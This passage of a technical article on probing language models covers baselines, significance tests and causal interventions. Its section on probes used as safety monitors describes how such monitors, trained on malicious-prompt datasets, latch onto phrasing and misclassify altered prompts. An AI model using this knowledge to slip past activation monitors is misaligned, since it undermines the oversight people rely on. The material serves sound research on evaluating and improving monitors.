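| Random LSTM on ELMo's trained word layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo's first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

On the random LSTM, the probe mostly linked neighbouring words, with a few simple exceptions. Trained ELMo scored 17 points higher on the same task with the same kind of probe, which is strong evidence that training contributed much of the structure.

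For ELMo, *B* was a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with just over a million weights, about as many as Zhang and Bowman's MLP. But the distance the probe computes between two words depends only on the difference between their vectors. Given static word vectors, it would place *chef* and *was* equally far apart in every sentence, however much treebank data it trained on. Hewitt and Manning found that reducing the output to 64 or 128 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. They accept that a deep network would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge.

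A low score from a probe with such a strict hypothesis may only mean that the hypothesis is wrong. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser that had an identical lightweight set of weights. The parser recovered more edges in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 points more in English. So the vectors contained syntactic information that the structural probe missed for reasons other than its size.

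Distances also don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning needed a second probe for each word's depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the probe to cover the direction and type of each relation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the original form, applying a 64-dimensional probe to current language models.

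White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to relax the linear restriction without adding any weights. They replaced the distance with one based on a kernel, a function that compares two vectors as if they had first gone through a non-linear transformation. Their best results came from the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2*σ*²).

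This distance grows at first and then levels off, at a scale set by *σ*. On multilingual BERT, it raised the share of true edges recovered in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. One of the other two kernels helped in only two languages, and the other helped in none. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly and note that the RBF kernel resembles the formula for self-attention.

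The scores don't support that conclusion. The RBF distance always increases when the linear distance does, so with the same matrix *B*, both probes rank all pairs of words by distance in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on this order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would recover exactly the same trees. The kernel must have helped by changing the training objective so that training found a better matrix. White and colleagues observe that the kernel makes the probe concentrate on words that are close together in the tree.

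### Days of the week in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. These are exceptions to the assumption, common among researchers, that a language model represents each feature as a single direction, so that moving the activations along it means more or less of something.

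The circular probe first reduces the activations to the five directions in which they vary most. It then uses a linear map to predict the coordinates of day *α* on a circle, cos(2π*α*/7) and sin(2π*α*/7).

As with Othello, the result depends on the probe's target. A linear probe trained to predict *α* itself would give a misleading result. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose the encoder places them in a perfect circle. The best linear regression on those two coordinates predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, and its R² is only 0.66. Yet a linear classifier with seven classes can name every day correctly, because a straight line can separate each point on the circle from the other six.

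Engels and colleagues describe these features as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, which a linear probe can find, but not in the sense that one dimension is enough to represent it. The circles also affected behaviour in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When the researchers moved the activations to another day's place on the circle, the models changed their answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 such questions right.

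Researchers don't yet know how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, and the circles for days, months and years ranked among the top 28 on their measures. They found few other such features that they could interpret. This would be expected if most features were single directions, but they say their method may also have missed some, particularly those with more than two dimensions. Other researchers have reported a helix for numbers and geometric structures for colours, places and times.

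Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether even the weekday circle is really a circle. An experiment by Engels and colleagues had suggested that it represents continuous time. If so, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late Monday. Gupta and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations halfway to the next or previous day, and the hour the model predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. After they subtracted the shifts that affect all seven days alike, the activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters with little in between.

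The seven-class linear classifier may be the better hypothesis for weekdays, even though the circular probe fits well. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may differ for a continuous concept such as colour.

These cases favour a weak version of the linear view, that a linear probe can recover most features if it has the right target and enough dimensions. They don't prove it, partly because features with a known linear form are the easiest to find. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csordás and others in which recurrent networks stored sequences in a non-linear form.

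### Absent or out of reach?

A lossless representation retains all information about the input, so the practical question is whether the encoder has at least partly computed the property. After a linear probe fails, a researcher can investigate this in four steps.

1. **Check the failure.** Compare the probe with a classifier that knows only simple facts about the input, such as Garg's summary of moves. Make sure that more examples or a different training objective wouldn't fix the problem.
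2. **Change the target.** Combine the label with something known from the input, such as whose turn it is, or replace a position in a cycle with its sine and cosine. Choose the target on one set of data and test it on another, because trying many targets can produce a good score by luck.
3. **Increase the capacity.** Train probes of several sizes on the same examples, as for an accuracy-complexity frontier. Train the same probes on an untrained copy of the encoder and on the raw input.
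4. **Look for a simpler code.** If a stronger probe succeeds only on the trained encoder, return to the second step and try to find a target that a linear probe can predict.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each result of the third step.

| Stronger probe on the trained encoder | Same probe on the untrained encoder and the raw input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails on both | The encoder has done much of the work, and the linear probe couldn't use the result |
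| Succeeds | Succeeds on either | The probe may have learned the property by itself |
| Fails | Succeeds on either | The encoder has made the property harder to extract |
| Fails | Fails on both | The encoder hasn't computed the property, or these probes can't extract it |

The Othello network fits the first row, at least in the comparison with its untrained copy. Many results are less clear-cut. For example, an MLP gained a few extra points on ELMo's dependency edges, which could come from syntax encoded in a non-linear form or from the probe's own learning.

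Changing the target also has limits, because combining the label with the wrong thing can make the new target trivial. For example, the exclusive-or of a disc's colour with itself is always 0, which any probe can predict. Whatever the researcher adds must be computable without the network and must not reveal the answer.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. To check it, a researcher can plant a property in the activations as the exclusive-or of two features and see whether the MLP finds it with the same number of examples. If the MLP misses the planted property, its failure on the real one is little evidence that the real one is absent. If the MLP finds it, the researcher can rule out codes about as simple as the exclusive-or. However, an encoder that held the property in a form as scrambled as a keyed hash would still produce the same results as one that had never computed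 it.

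## Which baseline supports which claim?

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe on a language model's activations to recognise which of ten emotions a written description expresses. The probe was right on 63.6% of new descriptions. How good that is depends on the baseline it is compared with.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 53.6 |
| Same procedure with shuffled training labels | 10.6 | 53.0 |
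| Same procedure on the model's token embeddings | 54.5 | 9.1 |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6 | 9.0 |

A word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model at all, achieves more than four fifths of the probe's gain over guessing. Only the remaining nine points or so can count as evidence about the model's layers, and a better text classifier might reduce them further. The probe did need fewer labels, though. With 80 training examples per emotion, it scored 58.7%, still higher than the word-count classifier scored with 320.

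### What each comparison rules out

Each baseline stands for a rival explanation of the probe's accuracy. If the probe does clearly better than the baseline, that explanation isn't enough.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or always giving the commonest label | Label frequencies account for the score | Whether the text, the probe or the encoder is responsible |
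| Same probe, shuffled training labels | A flaw in the scoring or the data raises every score | Anything that a real link between text and label can explain |
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | A lookup table would do as well | Whether crude clues from neighbouring words are enough |
| Classifier on the input text | The wording gives the label away | Whether a stronger text classifier would catch up |
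| Same probe on static embeddings | The words are enough without their context | Whether any mixing of neighbouring words would help as much |
| Random layers over trained embeddings | The architecture mixes the words usefully without training | How much the embeddings had already learned |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the identity of the words are enough | Whether the embeddings or the layers above them did the learning |
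| Random projection to the encoder's size | The probe benefits only from having more numbers to work with | Whether context or better word vectors made the difference |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same encoder | The encoder had already learned the property by then | What in the later training taught it |

None of these baselines shows that the encoder uses the property, which only an intervention can test.

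Some baseline names cover more than one test. Wieting and Kiela projected word embeddings up to the size of a trained encoder's output. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues projected a trained model's activations down to 64 numbers. Their probes generally did worse on these than on the full activations, so compression lost some of the information. But both come from the trained model, so comparing them can't measure what training contributed.

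*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests a random rotation of the activations as another baseline. This doesn't test a linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation in its weights without making them any larger. The baseline is useful for testing the claim that individual neurons represent the property, because a rotation spreads each neuron's activation over all the others.

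An earlier checkpoint differs from the final encoder only in how long it has trained, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the additional training. But the earlier checkpoint is already partly trained. If the final encoder barely beats a checkpoint from halfway through training, the encoder may have learned the property in the first half.

### Choosing a text classifier

Studies of large language models now often use a text classifier as their main baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe does better than both a baseline that always guesses the most common label and a classifier trained on the question's text. The text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that occur in most texts.

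The outcome depends on how good the text classifier is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore tests four inputs for predicting whether a prompt is unsafe: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. It uses the strongest, the character sequences, as the baseline.

Even that baseline may be too weak. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a transformer that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model reasons about synthetic logic questions, and a linear probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicts whether its final answer will be correct. Kirin kept only responses in which a detector found no answer in those tokens. The other predictors in the table use the same tokens. The scores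 are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.641 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

Using only the text, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, did as well as the probe, so the probe's lead over the word counts doesn't show that the activations reveal something the text does not. But DeBERTa's result is fragile because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

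The text classifier should also receive all the text that the activations could reflect. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene. Before the model had reasoned, probes did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt, but afterwards they did much better. The paper concludes that information about the decision arises during the reasoning. That may be right, but the classifier received only the prompt, and the model may have written what it was about to do in its reasoning. A classifier given both the prompt and the reasoning would show whether the activations add any information beyond the text.

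Yu and colleagues' comparison has the same gap, though another result partly fills it. They gave language models stories in which someone causes harm, and trained probes to predict five properties of the person's role, such as whether the person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Their text classifier used counts of three- to five-character strings in the story's text. The probes outperformed this classifier across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not consistently in the two smallest models.

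Those probes used activations from just before the model gave its judgment, after it had reasoned in writing, while the text classifier received only the story. But Yu and colleagues also probed the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Accuracy there was higher in four of the five models and slightly higher on average, at 73.8% compared with 71.1%. The written reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of the probes' lead over the text classifier.

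### A significance test with random networks

Comparisons with untrained networks often use a single set of random weights, although another set might score differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that uses many sets. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for that number.

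The test starts with a score for the trained network, such as the probe's accuracy on new text. The researcher then creates *B* copies of the network with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each, and counts how many do at least as well. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

The added ones count the trained network as one more member of the group. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among all *B* + 1 networks, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%.

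With *B* random networks, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), even if none of them matches the trained network. This minimum is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.040.

Twenty random networks are therefore just enough for one test at the 5% level, but a researcher who tests every layer has the same multiple-testing problem as the salmon study. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 layers of BERT-base, that gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Getting a p-value that small takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are not enough.

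The paper applies the test to three properties, with 100 random networks each time.

| Property | Encoder | Random weights in the comparison | Layers above the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT-base | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT-base | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Transformer blocks, but not embeddings | Final layers, by a wide margin |

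For the film reviews, a linear probe received the average of a layer's vectors over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random networks at the 5% level, meaning that for each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT.

### What a null result can show

The film-review result shows that accuracy well above chance was not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, at least with this probe and this much data. A random network preserves a lot of information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as *awful* are often enough to identify the sentiment.

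BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences leaves 900 for training, and each BERT vector has 768 numbers. By Cover's count, so few examples hardly constrain an unregularised linear probe's predictions. A probe trained on 50,000 reviews might well distinguish BERT from the random networks. BERT's advantage over them also grew in the later layers, as one would expect if the effect were real but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

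Results differ with other models and data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that detected sentiment from activations had an AUC of 0.97, 13 points higher than a classifier that used counts of words and word pairs.

BERT's outer layers did not beat the random networks on part of speech, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that those layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the words and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures what training adds to it, and for the outer layers that contribution was too small to detect with 500 sentences.

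In the experiment on places, the comparison networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random blocks. A linear probe on the embeddings alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, so the embeddings already contained some geographic information. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

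The paper concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random blocks doesn't establish this by itself, because random blocks made the coordinates harder to extract. A block that copied its input would keep R² at 0.45 and also score higher than the random networks. Showing that the layers add information about location requires comparing them directly with the embeddings.

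The number of standard deviations is also easy to misread, because it can be large either when the trained model scores much higher than the random networks or when the random networks all score about the same. A difference of a few hundredths in R² would be 25 standard deviations if the standard deviation across the random networks were only a thousandth or two.

### Adding to a baseline instead of subtracting it

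Most of these comparisons subtract the baseline's score from the representation's, which can hide what the representation adds. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing, their correction to Pimentel and colleagues' gain.

One probe receives the baseline vector and the representation joined end to end, and the other receives the baseline vector followed by zeros. The result is

score(baseline and representation) − score(baseline and zeros).

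If the score is the negative of the probe's loss in bits, this estimates the conditional usable information,

I*V*(*R* → *T* | *C*) = H*V*(*T* | *C*) − H*V*(*T* | *C*, *R*),

where *C* is the baseline, *R* the representation, *T* the label and *V* the family of probes.

Take a text of 100 words. Eighty of them each have only one possible tag, with 20 words for each of four tags. The other 20 can be nouns or verbs, and half are used as nouns. A static vector identifies the word, so it determines the tag for 80 words and leaves one bit of uncertainty for each of the other 20, an average of 0.2 bits per word. Now suppose a representation contains only a single number, which is 1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for one used as a verb, and 0 for every other word. A probe on that number can identify the tags of the 20 ambiguous words but can't distinguish among the four tags for the other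 80. That leaves two bits of uncertainty for each of those 80, an average loss of 1.6 bits per word.

Subtraction gives 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4 bits, as if the representation were worse than useless. A linear probe given both inputs can predict every tag, so conditional probing gives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is what the representation adds.

Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word layer as the baseline and measured five properties in the two layers above it. The new method narrowed the gap between those two layers on part of speech. On grammatical relations, it raised the second layer's score from 0.81 to 0.87 bits but hardly changed the first layer's (0.99 and 1.00). On named entities and sentiment, it changed the scores by at most 0.01 bits.

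One of those small differences is in the wrong direction. The conditional score should never be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe that receives both inputs can always ignore the baseline. Yet the first layer's score on sentiment fell from 0.18 bits when subtracted to 0.17 when conditional. These figures can therefore be expected to have errors of about 0.01 bits.

The choice of method made more difference on RoBERTa, where subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. According to the conditional scores, the information already in the word embeddings fades, while the information the model derives from context persists much deeper into the network.

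The baseline can be something other than a word vector. Kirin used the same approach to test whether the probe on Ouro-RLTT was merely detecting hard questions. On a second set of questions, the baseline combined the model's confidence with six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needed. This baseline had an AUC of 0.681 and the activations had 0.683, a difference of only 0.002. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, but the 95% interval for that increase included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

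Kirin also found that the method can fail. Earlier versions of the study had compressed the 24,576 activations and a handful of baseline features together, keeping the directions in which the combined data varied most. Because the activations far outnumbered the baseline features, the baseline features had almost no weight in the compressed data. The combined probe was effectively a probe on the activations alone, so its score did not measure what the activations added to the baseline features.

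A researcher can also hold a factor fixed instead of adding it to the baseline. Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so difficulty was equal within each pair. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was not only detecting hard questions. But a classifier using word counts from the same 48 tokens did so in 75%, so whatever the probe detected was also in the text.

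### Controls that mislead

Shuffled labels should bring a probe down to chance. They did in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but not in Kirin's. In a separate experiment, a probe ranked several candidate answers to the same question and counted as correct if its first choice was among the best. Random choice succeeds 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time.

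Kirin has not found the cause, but it may be the way the probe chooses. A linear ranking probe always picks an extreme candidate, the one furthest in one direction. If the best answers tend to stand out from the others in the activations, a probe with a random direction would pick them more often than random choice does. Luck may also have played a part, because Kirin trained only one shuffled probe for each setting. Repeating the shuffle 100 times would give a distribution of control scores, and the formula for random networks would then yield a p-value.

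Kirin's weakest result came at layer 8, on the model's first pass through its layers, where the real probe succeeded 40% of the time. That is 12 points above chance but only 6 points above the shuffled control. On the fourth pass, the lead over the control was 19 points. If Kirin had compared the probe only with chance, the first-pass result would have seemed about twice as strong.

A control can also score exactly as expected without testing the claim at issue. In the emotion experiment, the probe with shuffled labels scored 10.6%, almost exactly chance. This suggests that the test was sound, but it has no bearing on the 54.6% achieved with word counts, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the text as well as to the activations.

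The choice of layer can also bias a comparison. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the difference between the probe's peak score and the strongest baseline. If researchers select the peak on the test data, it tends to be partly luck, because it is the best of many attempts. If 32 layers are equally good and each score has an independent random error of two points, the best layer will look about four points better than it is. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors. *Why2Speak* avoids the problem by choosing the layer within the training data and using the test data only once.

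### When the probe is only a detector

Companies and safety researchers also train probes as monitors, for example to flag dangerous requests. The test for a monitor is whether it works, so it is not a flaw if the probe learned the task from its training data or if a random network's activations would work equally well. The relevant baseline is a classifier that takes the text as input, compared on accuracy, cost and reliability.

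McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the two as detectors of conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. They also used a classifier on word counts to find and remove training examples in which single words gave the label away.

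The best probes performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. Larger prompted models did better. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

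Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes. At that setting, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. In their system, the probe scores every conversation and passes those with the least certain scores to a language model. With the same amount of compute, this combination did better than either method alone, which suggests that the probe and the language model make different mistakes.

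Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, are more pessimistic. They trained probes on seven language models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes' accuracy was at least 98.8%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes recognised between 0% and 43.4% of malicious prompts from two other datasets.

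The near tie with naive Bayes doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same patterns, since two classifiers can both be nearly perfect for different reasons. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a further experiment, in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of these altered prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts, the share rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts in these datasets are phrased. An MLP probe failed in much the same way as the linear ones, so capacity was not the problem.

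When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes' failure is therefore better evidence of a problem with the training data than of a limit on what the models can recognise. If almost every malicious example is phrased in one way and almost every harmless example in another, training does not favour a probe that detects harmfulness over one that detects phrasing.

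Wang and colleagues compared probes with naive Bayes only on data from the training sources, so it remains unknown which would work better on new datasets, the comparison that matters most for choosing a detector. Each of their new test sets contains only malicious or only harmless prompts, so an accuracy near zero can mean either that the probe can't tell the two apart or that it still ranks malicious prompts higher but its threshold is wrong for the new data. In the second case, a few labelled examples could correct the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it considerably.

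How much a probe gains over a text classifier also depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a classifier using counts of words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and on attempts to circumvent a model's safety training, which often contain distinctive vocabulary. For toxic language, its AUC was 0.904 with about 5,082 training labels but 0.836 with 500. A team with few labels may therefore do better with a probe, even for a property that word counts could detect with more labels.

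## Do interventions and newer decoding methods avoid the problem?

An encoder may not use the information a probe finds, even when the probe beats every baseline. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training encoders on data in which one property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example, so it could not help predict the answer. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

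For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random samples of equal size from the full dataset. They probed all the encoders with an MLP with 200 hidden units. The table shows results for an LSTM whose states they averaged over the sentence; guessing gives 50%.

| Initial word embeddings | Training data | Tense | Number of the subject | Number of the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Random sample | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
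| GloVe | Property held constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Random sample | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property held constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Holding tense constant lowered the probe's accuracy by less than a point. Across four encoders and all three properties, the drop was at most 2.6 points. The choice of embeddings made a much larger difference, about 19 points for tense. Much of what the probe found therefore came from GloVe rather than from the inference task.

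The control datasets were not perfectly uniform, because the rules for sorting sentences agreed with the probing task's labels only 88% to 89% of the time. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial data. The encoder received two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, half the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the answer. The encoder solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier trained on its vectors could tell whether a *c* was present 90.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

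Changing the probe's capacity made little difference to this conclusion. Ravichander and colleagues tried probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units. Larger probes were not always more accurate, and every probe detected the *c* well above chance. The vectors did contain this information, so a weaker probe would not have prevented anyone from concluding that the encoder used it. Reducing the encoder's size did help, since smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less information about the *c*.

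Untrained LSTMs also keep traces of earlier inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that training caused the encoder to represent the *c*. Training may have just left an existing trace in place.

### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues' finding that a model may not use what a probe can decode comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which they removed properties from BERT's representations. The removal starts with a linear probe. For a yes/no property, the probe's weights form a vector *w*, and its score for a representation *h* is *w*·*h*, plus a constant. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w* gives

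*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1). The score without the constant is 2, and ‖*w*‖² is 1, so *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Every representation altered this way has the same score, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. Another direction may still predict the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered vectors and removes its direction too, repeating this until linear probes do no better than always giving the most common label. The altered vectors then go through the rest of the model, which in BERT's case predicts a word.

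Elazar and colleagues also used this method to reassess earlier claims about which layers of BERT handle which kinds of linguistic information.

The test removes only information that a linear probe can find. If the encoder stores a property as the exclusive-or of two activations, a linear probe can't detect it and the test leaves it in place, so later layers can still compute the property and use it. A small effect on behaviour is therefore evidence only about linearly encoded information.

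Ravichander and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they tried to remove the *c* by training the encoder to solve its task while also preventing a classifier from detecting the *c*. In one run, that classifier's accuracy fell to 42.7%, below chance, but a new classifier trained on the same encoder's vectors detected the *c* every time. The training had made one classifier fail without removing the information from the vectors.

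Removal can also take away too much. A linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has 45 weight vectors, so one round can remove up to 45 directions, and ten rounds could remove up to 450 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base. Some of these directions will also carry other information, such as which word it is, and losing that could harm the model's predictions even if the model never used the tags. Researchers therefore need to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

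An intervention that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the model ignores the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers disable one, another can compensate.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

With causal abstraction, researchers try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm and stores the algorithm's variables in its activations. For example, the sentence "Anna and Ben were at the station. Ben gave a ticket to" should continue with *Anna*. One algorithm for this task uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person's name. If a network works this way, changing the variable from "second" to "first" should change its answer from *Anna* to *Ben*.

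A single neuron is unlikely to hold the variable, so researchers look for an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable and test whether they match it in five steps.

1. Run the network on the sentence about Anna and Ben, and apply φ to the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Do the same for another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver.
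3. Replace the reserved coordinates from the first sentence with those from the second.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and run the remaining layers.
5. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap, which is *Ben*.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers over many such pairs. In the usual method, φ is a rotation or reflection of the activation space, so it is linear. Researchers train it to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. φ is therefore a trained component with its own capacity, like a probe.

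Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some set of activations.
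- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some room to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ so that every coordinate identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs then creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. Ordinary inputs therefore don't determine which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to this combination, so φ⁻¹ can be defined to assign activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, φ contains a lookup table with the correct answer for every swap. The result is the causal counterpart of the fact that some probe can fit any labels on distinct vectors.

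### Alignment maps on random networks

The theorem proves only that a suitable φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. For a non-linear φ, they used a reversible neural network of adjustable size. They tested it on the sentence task above, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights.

With random weights, models of every size reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although a random model can't complete the sentences. The two smallest models couldn't complete them even after training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because its fifth assumption fails. The high accuracy is probably possible because the score includes only runs with a swap, in which φ⁻¹ supplies the activations for the remaining layers. Training φ can therefore make it produce whatever activations lead to the right name, even if the network would not produce them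 by itself.

Sutter and colleagues also tested small MLPs on a task with four short vectors. The correct answer is "true" when the vectors are equal in both the first pair and the last pair, or in neither. On MLPs with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Alignment failed for one algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from there. The theorem implies that a perfect φ should exist for it, but on a trained MLP even the non-linear map stayed at about 50% on new examples. The map matched over 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It could memorise a small set of swaps but apparently lacked the capacity to represent the function that the proof describes.

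Testing on new data can also reveal that a map has learned too much by itself. In the main experiment on Pythia, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-weight model and remained perfect on the trained one. Its earlier success on the random model evidently depended on familiar names, much as a probe's success on a control task depends on familiar words. This is the most encouraging result in the study, though it comes from one task and one size of model.

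### What a linear map restores

With a linear φ, the score depended much more on whether the model had learned the task. The 410-million-weight Pythia began to complete the sentences correctly after about 3,000 training steps. The largest non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and came close to perfect only at the end.

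Linear maps can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer. For example, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the intermediate steps are different. Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With a linear map, each network matched its own algorithm almost perfectly from the second layer on, but matched the other algorithm only about 75% of the time for one network and 65% for the other. With a non-linear map, both networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly.

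This test favours linear maps because the training forced each network to store the intermediate results in fixed groups of neurons. A network trained without this constraint might store them in a form that no linear map can separate. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it can learn part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe the variables are linearly encoded. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. Researchers were divided over the same problem with probes.

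### Interpretable features in random networks

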